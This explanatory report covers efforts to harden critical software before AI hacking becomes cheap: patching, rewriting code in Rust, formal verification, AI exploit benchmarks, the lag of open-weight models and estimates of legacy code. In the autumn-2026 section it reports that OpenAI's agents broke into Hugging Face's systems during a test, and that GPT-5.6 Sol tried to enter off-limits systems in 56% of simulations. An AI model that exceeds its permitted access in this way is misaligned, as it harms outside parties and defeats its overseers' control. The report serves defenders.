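# Hardening the world's software before AI hacking matures

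## What is the proposal to harden software first, and why the hurry?

Hardening software means changing it or its surroundings to make it harder to attack. Engineers have always done this, but mostly one flaw at a time and after someone noticed the flaw. Since 2025, some researchers, an AI company and a British government agency have argued for doing it in advance and on a much larger scale, because AI systems have become good at finding and exploiting flaws. The plan is to use the same AI systems to repair the software behind banks, hospitals, power grids and governments, rewrite it or prove it correct before AI-driven attacks become cheap and common.

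### The Heartbleed flaw

Heartbleed, a software flaw discovered in 2014, illustrates most of the vocabulary. It was in OpenSSL, a free library of ready-made code that many websites use to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL lets a computer check that the other end of a connection is still there by sending a short message and its stated length. The other end then sends the same message back. For two years, OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the actual length. An attacker could send "hello", give the length as 500, and receive "hello" followed by the next 495 characters in the server's memory. Those characters might include a password or the private key that the site uses to prove its identity. One request could return up to 64 kilobytes, and about half a million web servers were vulnerable.

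The missing comparison was a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. The message with the false length was an exploit, a working way to use the vulnerability. A patch is a code change meant to remove a vulnerability. The tiny Heartbleed patch makes the program add 19 bytes of packaging to the stated length and discard the message if the total exceeds what arrived. Until the OpenSSL team released the patch on 7 April 2014, Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone finds or uses before a fix exists. It is listed as CVE-2014-0160 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, whose entries are called CVEs.

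OpenSSL is written in C, which, like C++, is a memory-unsafe language. A C program refers to data by its address in memory, and the language does not stop it from reading past the end of one piece of data into the next. Writing past the end is worse, because attackers can then overwrite other data or insert their own instructions. In a memory-safe language such as Java, Go or Rust, a block of data comes with a record of its size, so the Heartbleed mistake would have ended in an error message. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, also rejects many other misuses of memory before the program runs. However, programmers can mark parts of a Rust program as unsafe, and some of the checks don't apply there.

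### Three methods and the people behind them

The oldest method is to find flaws and patch them one by one. Each repair is small because it leaves the rest of the program alone, but the method removes only the flaws that somebody has found. A large effort to do this began in April 2026 with *Project Glasswing* (2026), in which Anthropic gave organisations that maintain critical software access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview. Under a practice called coordinated disclosure, well-meaning finders report a flaw to the maintainer, the person responsible for the code and often a volunteer, before making it public. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) describes the convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner.

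Rewriting goes further by translating a whole program from C or C++ into a memory-safe language, which largely eliminates memory errors, including those nobody had found. In 2025, *The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, proposed that a purpose-built non-profit use AI to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. The work would begin with libraries that many products depend on and few people maintain, such as code that interprets incoming data or handles network traffic. The paper cites an estimate that memory errors account for around 70% of the vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. That figure covers only those two languages, and programs in memory-safe languages can still have other vulnerabilities. As the paper points out, the 2021 Log4j vulnerability, which let attackers into systems around the world, was in a library written in Java,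 a memory-safe language.

Formal verification is the most demanding of the methods. Somebody writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must and must not do, and then a machine-checkable mathematical proof that the program meets it. For the OpenSSL feature, the specification might require every reply to contain exactly the characters the sender transmitted. The proof would cover every possible message, not just the ones a test tries. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *A shallow dive into formal verification*, explains the difference with the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), where each is the sum of the two before it. Every third number is even, because odd plus odd is even and odd plus even is odd, so the pattern odd, odd, even repeats forever. This reasoning covers the whole list, which nobody could inspect number by number. Proofs about programs use the same sort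 of reasoning but are far longer, and people write them in proof assistants such as Lean, which check every step.

Guarantees of this kind vary in strength. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who once ran a verification programme at the American defence research agency DARPA, described the range in a late 2025 interview on Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. It runs from Java's routine check that a program never adds a number to something that isn't one, at the weak end, to a proof that the code does exactly what its specification demands, at the strong end. Such a proof has taken years of expert work.

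Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has a particular reason to want the strongest form of hardening, because programs on a blockchain hold money and their owners often cannot alter them or reverse a theft. He would let AI write both the program and the proof, so that a person has to read only the statement being proved. He expects AI bug-finding to be a severe but temporary difficulty, after which defenders will be better off than before. He would reserve the strictest treatment for a small secure core of software, and he grants that verification works best where the goal is much simpler to state than the program that achieves it.

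Nora Ammann runs the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Her letter in SoTA Letters, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, compares the task with the repairs made before 2000, when thousands of teams corrected programs that stored years as two digits. She calls AI hacking the new millennium bug, "minus the certainty of the date". The letter advertised £20 million for AI-assisted verification, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight funded projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Fisher, who has since become ARIA's head, had already made the same comparison on Cognitive Revolution. She thought the tools for a general rewrite were arriving, and that the open question was when society would be motivated enough to use them.

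### Four links in a chain

Whichever method engineers choose, no one is safer until somebody finds the weakness, somebody writes a fix, the maintainer releases it, and operators install it. A delay at any one of these steps can be enough to let an attacker exploit the weakness before the fix is installed.

The Heartbleed flaw took more than two years to find. The faulty code entered OpenSSL on 31 December 2011, and Neel Mehta of Google reported it on 1 April 2014. Engineers at Codenomicon found the same flaw independently that week, so defenders can hardly assume they are the only ones looking. Writing and releasing the patch took six days, but many devices went without it for years. On 8 April, the day after the release, someone used Heartbleed to steal the social insurance numbers of 900 people from the Canada Revenue Agency. In June 2014, 309,197 public web servers were still vulnerable,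 and a search in July 2019 found 91,063 vulnerable devices.

Like a patch, rewritten and verified software has to be installed, and Bradley and Sastry list slow installation among the limits of their plan. Operators of critical infrastructure often keep outdated software because they worry about compatibility or about disturbing a system that works. A rewrite also creates a difficulty that a patch does not, because maintainers who know only C would have to take on a library in Rust.

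### The argument for hurrying

The case for haste starts with how much easier attacks have become. Finding a flaw and building an exploit used to require skills that few people had, which protected a lot of bad code. Anthropic reported that by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The method was simple. According to Ammann in SoTA Letters, a short script told the model to go through the code one file at a time, look for a usable flaw, and confirm it by trying to exploit it, with experts giving only occasional guidance.

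AI also reduces the labour needed to repair software. Bradley and Sastry argue that engineers have long known how to make software safer but have lacked the labour to do it. Converting even a moderately sized C program to Rust used to take several person-years, and they write that AI now translates well enough for human review to be the slower part. According to SoTA Letters, verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about 27 person-years. Most of the effort in verification went into finding proofs rather than checking them, and AI agents have become good at finding them.

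On Cognitive Revolution, Fisher said that AI was helping attackers at every level of skill, from beginners to governments, and Fisher and Byron Cook of Amazon agreed that it helps defenders as well. If attack and repair both get cheaper, the two effects might cancel out. Those who favour hardening think the order of events gives defenders the advantage, because no attacker can use a flaw that a developer removed before release, however good the attacker's model is. Bradley and Sastry think the balance could shift far towards defenders if the cost of removing flaws before release came close to zero, although they do not attempt a full analysis.

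Defenders need the models before attackers do. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale and gave it to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. In June 2026 it announced about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water and health care. By October it was offering later models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access.

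Defenders need to start at once because their head start is temporary. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027) and might release them without safeguards against misuse. In April, the company had written that defending the world's software might take years.

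The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that early access to a model leads to early repair. Early access greatly speeds up finding flaws, but it speeds up the other three steps much less. Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch what the model had found, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down its reports. Attackers can still find the flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed. AI can help with the later steps too, and many Glasswing partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches by June, but making a patch easier to write doesn't make operators less afraid that it will break a working system.

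### When is AI hacking "mature"?

How much time defenders have depends on which models count. If the best model in any laboratory counts, AI hacking was mature, or close to it, in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic judged that models could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The alternative is to count only models that anyone can run cheaply and without the developer's safeguards. These would most likely be open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

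The gap between the two may be short. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted in April that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements that every other laboratory was pursuing, not from special training. Similar abilities could therefore soon reach criminals and governments, or everyone through open models. This is partly why ARIA changed course. Its programme had started from the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might never become openly available, which the agency now considers false.

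Under the two measures, different defenders face different deadlines. A foreign intelligence service that has its own leading model, or has stolen one, doesn't need to wait for a cheap version, so a defence ministry or a grid operator may have no head start left. A small hospital worried mainly about ransomware gangs probably has until capable models become cheap and lose their safeguards. For ordinary attacks, software needs to be hardened before that later date.

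### Is patching an endless chase?

Some advocates of verification think that finding and patching bugs won't keep defenders ahead of attackers, however fast it gets. Galois, a company that works on formal verification and so has a commercial interest in the argument, makes the case most bluntly in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had used Mythos and other AI models to fix 423 security bugs in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois found this alarming because attackers with similar models could have found the same bugs, nobody knows how many are left, and an attacker needs only one good flaw while the defender has to find them all. Ammann also calls find-and-patch a cat-and-mouse game, because better models help both sides about equally at finding flaws, but only the defender then has to test a fix, make it work with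 old systems and follow rules about downtime.

Serious attacks often have to chain several vulnerabilities together, as Mythos Preview did to take complete control of a Linux machine, so the claim that one flaw is enough is too strong. Ammann accepts that every patch makes such chains harder to build. Proving software correct doesn't fully secure it either, because a proof rules out only what the specification covers, and operators still have to install the verified version.

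Mozilla drew the opposite lesson from its own experience. In remarks that Buterin cites with approval, it argued that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can at last find them all. The disagreement is over whether repeated searches of the same program eventually stop finding new defects, and the early evidence leans towards Galois. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 148. A search that looks thorough with one model can miss many vulnerabilities that a later model finds. Mozilla's optimism would be better supported if a still stronger model searched the patched browser and found only a handful.

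## How good is AI at attacking software, and how fast is it improving?

An attacker has to find a vulnerability, build an exploit for it, and then use the resulting access to reach something worth stealing or breaking. Researchers now test AI models on each of these tasks. By autumn 2026 the best models could do all of them unaided against many realistic targets, but their results against the best-defended ones were mixed. Models that anyone can download were some months behind.

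### Building exploits for known flaws

Many flaws first show up when an odd input crashes a program, and someone then has to work out whether an attacker could do anything worse with them. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents, which are models that run commands and use tools by themselves, could do that job. Its 898 test cases come from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as OpenSSL, 185 in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. For each case, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then had two hours to run its own code on the target, where the researchers had hidden a secret that only a successful attacker could read. A second AI checked that the agent had used the intended flaw.

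Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 120. Claude Opus 4.6, only two months older than Mythos Preview, succeeded in 15. Opus 4.6 also stopped making progress after half an hour, while Mythos Preview, in a longer trial, was still producing new exploits well after two hours. An attempt with GPT-5.5 cost about $35 on average, or roughly $260 per working exploit including failed attempts.

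The researchers got these numbers with standard protections switched off. Modern systems make memory errors harder to exploit, for instance by placing data at random addresses so attackers can't predict where it is. When Wang and colleagues turned such protections on and reran the successful cases, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. This is encouraging for hardening because these protections work without anyone having to find the flaw first.

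In another respect, the totals understate what the agents did. Mythos Preview obtained the secret 226 times, including 69 times through a flaw other than the assigned one. GPT-5.5 obtained it 210 times, including 90 through a different flaw. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its normal protections on. It marks 16 stages between running the faulty line and taking full control. Google pays $10,000 for the first full exploit of any of these flaws. Eight publicly available models routinely reached the faulty code and often crashed the engine. Of these, only GPT-5.5 gained full control, on a single flaw and only when it ran in OpenAI's own agent software. The unreleased Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 flaws.

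Less than four months later, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on the test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI warns that the score may be too high because Astra's training data may have included the flaws. In one case, Astra couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra on 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August, after its training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on these, according to noze's article *GPT-6 Astra*. This score is the better guide to how well Astra can exploit newly disclosed flaws. During this test, Astra also found two unreported V8 flaws and used them in its exploits.

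Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze, compared with 17.5% for Mythos Preview in May. Part of that rise may come from differences in the test rules, since OpenAI used slightly fewer cases and limited how much text Astra could produce instead of how long it could take.

### Finding new flaws in real software

In both tests, the agent doesn't have to find the flaw it is supposed to exploit. OpenAI's internal safety rules set a higher bar, called the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when told only the goal. OpenAI decided that Astra was its first model to meet this threshold.

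Much of the evidence came from two long trials. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. In the first trial, Astra took 29 hours to break through all the defences in the experts' copy of a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. In the second trial, it went from an ordinary user account to complete control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

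An outside test found more modest abilities. Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges on current commercial and open-source products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86, up from 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none of the seven in the top "elite" class. It never broke into a fully hardened target. It broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's sandbox off. A real attacker would also have had to get through the sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage when one part of a program fails.

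OpenAI and Irregular may have reached different results because they used different products or let the model work for different lengths of time. Outsiders can't yet check this because OpenAI withheld the names of its targets until their makers could fix them. Both sets of results show sharp improvement within one generation of models, along with a fall in price. According to OpenAI, Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol.

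Astra hardly needs a program's source code, which companies sometimes count on attackers not having. On a test of working out how a finished program functions without seeing the source, Astra fully solved 99.2% of 262 cases within four tries, and Sol solved 68.7%. Astra's large improvement over Sol at breaking in did not extend to evasion, where Astra succeeded 52% of the time in Irregular's exercises and Sol 51%. An organisation that watches its network closely may therefore still catch an intruder who got in through an unknown flaw.

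In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's internal hacking tests. Its successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, is Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity and is available only to organisations that pass the company's checks.

### Whole networks, and the pace of improvement

Exploits only get an attacker into a network. To test the later stages of an attack, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second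 range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. It was the first model to complete both. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network. The agent starts with access to the network, no one is defending it, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI also built the ranges with a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. The results are mainly a warning about small organisations with weak defences and nobody monitoring their networks.

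AISI tracks improvement by the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert, which AISI either measures or asks experts to estimate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above even the faster trend.

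Other groups have found similar rates. The safety research firm Lyptus Research tested models against ten security professionals and found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the evaluator METR's data on software engineering in general.

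These figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because the exercises have become too easy. AISI's longest exercise takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI had limited how much text it could process to keep the results comparable with older models. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the length of task the models can complete. Anthropic had the same problem in April, when no public exploit test was hard enough for Mythos Preview. The research group Epoch AI thinks this is one reason some early comparisons didn't show how far Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5 at building exploits. A doubling time of around five months is a fair summary of progress up to early 2026. Progress since then has probably been faster, but nobody has enough long tasks to measure by how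 much.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

For most defenders, the more important date is when such abilities reach models without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best open-weight model AISI had tested. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short exercises and Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, on the ranges. AISI has more confidence in the exercise results because the comparison used 70 exercises and only a few ranges.

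The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, so AISI asked again. By contrast, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards a single exploit when Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's standard filters on. Such filters are strong but not perfect. According to OpenAI, Astra itself refused 91.5% of the time when given prompts designed to trick it into helping with attacks, and OpenAI adds further layers of protection.

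Within weeks, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had a stronger open model, Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July with plans to publish the parameters by the 27th. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but gained full control with none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading closed models did so with 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leaders, though it completed every step in one of its ten attempts.

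If a lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to the big jump of spring 2026, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027. But Kimi K3 scored zero on exploit-building three months after Mythos Preview scored 18, which suggests that this skill may take longer to copy than the others. AISI also cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the spring jump. Anthropic's June forecast for rival models, which runs to June 2027, allows a little more time. Either way, defenders have a head start of months, and those who had to wait for access to the closed models have less.

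### Patches and rumours as clues

Publishing a fix uses up part of the head start. When an open-source project releases a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see which lines were wrong. Everyone who hasn't installed the patch is then running a program with a publicly known flaw. Attackers have always been able to work backwards from a patch to an exploit, but on a well-protected program this took an expert. ExploitBench measures this skill, since Lee and Brumley gave each agent the patch along with the old code. In November 2026 Google reported a tool that turns patches into exploits. Not every patch reveals enough to build a working exploit, and Mythos Preview fell short of full control on 23 of the 41 flaws. But an attacker can try every new patch at little cost and needs only some of them to work.

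Attackers may not even need a patch to find a flaw. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, found that a hint was enough for an agent to locate one. Results from ExploitGym make this plausible, because agents that had a reason to study one part of a program often found other flaws close by. Coordinated disclosure rests on the assumption that a flaw stays secret as long as its details do. If a hint is enough, maintainers would also have to hide which component they are working on, which is difficult for projects that discuss and store their code in public. This is partly why people were so alarmed in October 2026, when word of two critical flaws in the programming language PHP leaked early.

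### Attacks in autumn 2026

Reports from Britain, Japan and the United States suggest that attackers are using AI more. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek.

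It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve it, but breach counts don't show how each intruder got in, and one flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of reports. The British agency's account is the most informative because it describes the methods. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

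In tests, the open models of summer 2026 were poor at building new exploits for hardened software, but they could sometimes work their way through a poorly maintained network for less than the price of a dinner for two. Attackers who go after many targets can tolerate a low success rate, and they don't need zero-days while so many systems have old flaws and weak passwords.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models, while taking the ExploitGym test. No criminal was directing them. Because the systems belonged to a working company, the break-in is stronger evidence of AI's hacking ability than any score on a simulated network. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to tighten security. It later built simulations of the test with tempting off-limits systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards,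 tried to get into them 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

The British agency's reassurance therefore applies to the attackers it has seen so far. Good practice relies heavily on installing patches promptly, which does nothing against a flaw that has no patch and helps less as exploits follow patches more quickly. Once open-weight models can build exploits as Mythos Preview did in April, even organisations that follow good practice fully will find that their security depends much more on how few flaws their software contains.

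## How much memory-unsafe and legacy code does the world run?

Estimates of how much dangerous old code exists often conflate memory-unsafe code with legacy code. Memory-unsafe code is code of any age written in C, C++ or a few similar languages. Legacy code is old code, in any language, that few people understand or can safely change. A 30-year-old C program that nobody maintains is both. The Linux kernel is memory-unsafe but isn't legacy code, because many programmers understand it. A bank's payment system in COBOL, a business language from around 1960, is legacy code, but COBOL gives programmers little direct access to memory, so translating the system into Rust would remove few of its flaws. The harder task with COBOL is changing one part of a system without breaking another.

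### The COBOL totals

The best-known total for COBOL is about 220 billion lines. In *5,000,000,000 per Year*, Bray (2004) reports hearing it from the head of a company that converted old systems, who credited the research firm Gartner and added that programmers were writing five billion new lines a year. The Stack attributes the same total to Reuters in 2017. If both 2004 figures had been right and nobody had retired any COBOL, the total would have reached about 285 billion by 2017.

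Cobsolete, a blog by a critic of COBOL, offers a possible origin for the 220 billion figure. In 1995 Gartner projected that repairing programs for the year 2000 would cost $1 a line, or $300 billion in total. Other people took this to mean that the world had 300 billion lines of code. They then applied a 1997 survey's finding that 50 to 60% of code was COBOL, though all 421 organisations surveyed used mainframes, the large central computers on which most COBOL runs. That gives 150 to 180 billion lines, which later writers rounded up. This is the blogger's reconstruction and doesn't produce exactly 220 billion, but it would explain why the number hardly changed for so long.

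The rival figure of about 800 billion lines comes from Micro Focus, a company that sold COBOL tools. It hired the survey firm Vanson Bourne to replace an estimate based on data from the mid-1990s. Vanson Bourne's *Size of COBOL* (2022) says Micro Focus also saw a chance to "own" the subject. The firm surveyed 1,104 people who worked with COBOL. Respondents estimated how many lines they supervised, then how many their organisation had in use, and said how sure they were (Mortimer and Airey, 2024, *How much COBOL is really out there?*). Only 40% were very confident. The researchers adjusted for respondents' uncertainty and for duplicate code, then weighted the results by Micro Focus's own estimates of the market for each type of computer. The result was 775 to 850 billion lines, about 83% of them on IBM's main mainframe system.

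That range is far too narrow. It depends on market estimates that Mortimer and Airey don't give, and the survey was open to anyone, so people with a lot of COBOL were probably more likely to answer. A 2021 survey by the Open Mainframe Project, an industry group, led to an estimate of 250 billion lines, which TechChannel's *COBOL Survey Results Prove Pervasiveness, Value and a Bright Future* describes as an extrapolation. The two surveys' totals differ by a factor of three, though they were done within about a year of each other. A few firms with very large codebases can easily cause such a gap. Among the financial firms in the 2021 survey, over 15% had less than a million lines of COBOL, while about 7% had more than a billion.

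Bank of New York Mellon had 343 million lines of COBOL in 112,500 programs in 2012, according to Increment's *It's COBOL all the way down*. A world total of 250 billion lines would equal about 730 such banks, and 800 billion about 2,300. CWI's *COBOL MAINFRAME 2024* (2024) describes a Dutch meeting where the speaker estimated that the people in the room were responsible for 1.5 billion lines. A few hundred billion is the safer estimate of the world total, though nobody has ruled out 800 billion.

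COBOL is also hard to analyse with general tools. Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* quotes the makers of a COBOL compiler, who warn that a compiler strictly following the 1985 standard would reject most existing programs, because every vendor added its own features. The original programmers have often left, too. Van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* points out that legacy systems run taxes, payments and social security, where a small change in behaviour could cause thousands of wrong payments.

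### Counting C and C++ in open source

Figures for open-source code are firmer because anyone can download the code and count it. Wheeler's *More Than a Gigabuck* found over 30 million lines in Red Hat Linux 7.1, a complete operating system from 2001. Wheeler's *Counting Source Lines of Code (SLOC)* reports that 71% of them were C and 15% were C++.

The most useful recent count is *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, with the FBI and agencies in Australia and Canada. It covers 172 projects from a list of critical open-source software and excludes blank lines, comments and data files. Of 314.8 million lines, 173.6 million (55%) were in memory-unsafe languages.

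The 55% is too high because the list includes four nearly identical copies of the Linux kernel. Counting the kernel once leaves about 103 million memory-unsafe lines out of 240 million, or 43%. The count also has smaller oddities, such as 2.2 million memory-unsafe lines for ua-parser-js, a JavaScript library for recognising browsers, and none for U-Boot, a C program that starts up many small devices. CISA says it didn't check the counting tool's accuracy.

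A few huge projects hold most of the 103 million lines. The Linux kernel, Chromium (the open-source basis of Chrome) and Firefox account for just over half, and two compilers bring the share to two thirds. Nearly half of the projects contain no memory-unsafe code. By coincidence, Bradley and Sastry propose translating almost exactly the same amount of code into Rust, but they would begin with small libraries, not browsers and kernels.

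Programs written in memory-safe languages still depend on C. CISA found that half of the software that runs PHP programs is memory-unsafe, as is 40% of the standard software for running Python. Programs also use outside libraries, called dependencies. Home Assistant, which controls household devices, has no memory-unsafe code of its own but gets 44,000 lines of it through 44 dependencies. Distribution, a tool for storing and sharing packaged software, grows from 600,000 lines to 18 million when its 283 dependencies are included, and 227,000 of those lines are memory-unsafe. These numbers are too low because CISA didn't trace every indirect dependency. For example, a dependency of a third program, Ansible, relies on OpenSSL, which CISA didn't count.

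Line counts for a single system also depend on the counting rules. A Strange Attractor puts Linux at about 40 million lines and Chrome at about 50 million. CISA counted 26.0 million for Linux and 34.7 million for Chromium, probably in large part because it left out blank lines, comments and data. Only 17.7 million of Chromium's lines are memory-unsafe, so a project to rid Chrome of memory errors would have to deal with far fewer than 50 million lines.

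### A rough world total for C and C++

None of these counts includes private code. Google alone had about 2 billion lines in all languages, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google runs on 5000 times more code than the original space shuttle* (2016). Van Deursen puts Microsoft's C and C++ at a billion lines, in a comment on a December 2025 job advertisement. The Microsoft engineer who wrote the advertisement hoped to eliminate all of that code by 2030 but gave no total, so the billion is a loose figure.

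Firmware, the software built into devices, is even harder to see. An older IT-Online report puts a high-end car at 100 million lines of code and a Boeing 787 at about 10 million. Manufacturers also copy open-source libraries into their products and sometimes alter them, so one library can exist in many versions its maintainer doesn't know about, including some in devices that nobody can update.

Bitfield Consulting's *Rewriting the world in Rust* says the world runs on "hundreds of millions" of lines of memory-unsafe code. That must be too low if Microsoft alone has a billion. The table below estimates how much C and C++ is in use by scaling up the known figures with guessed multipliers. It counts each program once, however many copies exist.

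| Part of the total | How the estimate works | Low (billion lines) | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open source | 3, 10 or 30 times the 103 million lines from CISA's count | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
| Software in companies | 3, 10 or 30 times Microsoft's supposed billion | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Cars and other devices | 10, 40 or 200 times the code in a high-end car, ignoring shared code | 1 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | | 4 | 15 | 53 |

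The result is about 15 billion lines, with a range of 4 to 53 billion. It depends most on the assumption about companies' private code. Changing that assumption from the low guess to the high one adds 27 billion lines, compared with 19 billion for devices and less than 3 billion for open source.

A check based on labour suggests a figure in the upper part of the range or above it. Wheeler's estimate that Red Hat Linux 7.1 took about 8,000 person-years implies 3,750 lines per person per year. Cobsolete mentions 4 million C++ programmers, who at that rate would write 15 billion lines a year. If between a tenth and a half of what they wrote over 20 years were still running, that would be 30 to 150 billion lines. Ganssle's old guess of a trillion lines for all the world's software, including COBOL and firmware, is consistent with anything in that range. Even the low total in the table is about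 40 times what Bradley and Sastry propose to translate.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

The claim that memory errors cause about 70% of serious vulnerabilities comes from a handful of very large C and C++ programs. In *What science can tell us about C and C++'s security*, Gaynor collected figures from Google, Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Ubuntu, and concluded that anyone with millions of lines in these languages should expect at least 65% of their vulnerabilities to be memory errors. Apple, for example, fixed 261 vulnerabilities in iOS 12, its 2018 phone software, of which 173 (66%) were memory errors. Rust would have prevented 51 (74%) of the bugs examined in Mozilla's component for styling web pages.

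The companies counted different things. Slashdot's *Chromium Project Finds 70% of Its Serious Security Bugs Are Memory Safety* reported that Google's 70% for Chrome was a share of 912 bugs rated high or critical and fixed since 2015. Microsoft's 70% covered all its security updates over 12 years. The Ubuntu figure of 65% covered six months of updates to the Linux kernel. Because such different counts agree so closely, they are good evidence that memory-safety bugs made up roughly two-thirds of the security bugs in big C and C++ programs, at least around 2020. Android's share has since fallen sharply as its developers have written more new code in safer languages.

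These shares cover only the flaws that people found and fixed. Memory errors may be somewhat overrepresented because they often crash a program, which makes them easier for automated tests to catch than a mistake in deciding who may see a file.

The share of memory errors varies much more among flaws that attackers have used. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies zero-days, found that 39 of the 58 zero-days used in attacks in 2021 (67%) were memory errors, a figure CISA cites in arguing for safer languages. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 90 zero-days for 2025 and puts the memory share at roughly 35%. The two Google teams may have compiled their lists differently, but the targets had clearly changed. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 zero-days, far below their share in 2021 and 2022, while business software and equipment reached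 a record 48%. Attackers of business products often used command injection, where a program runs text from an outsider as a command, and Rust doesn't prevent this.

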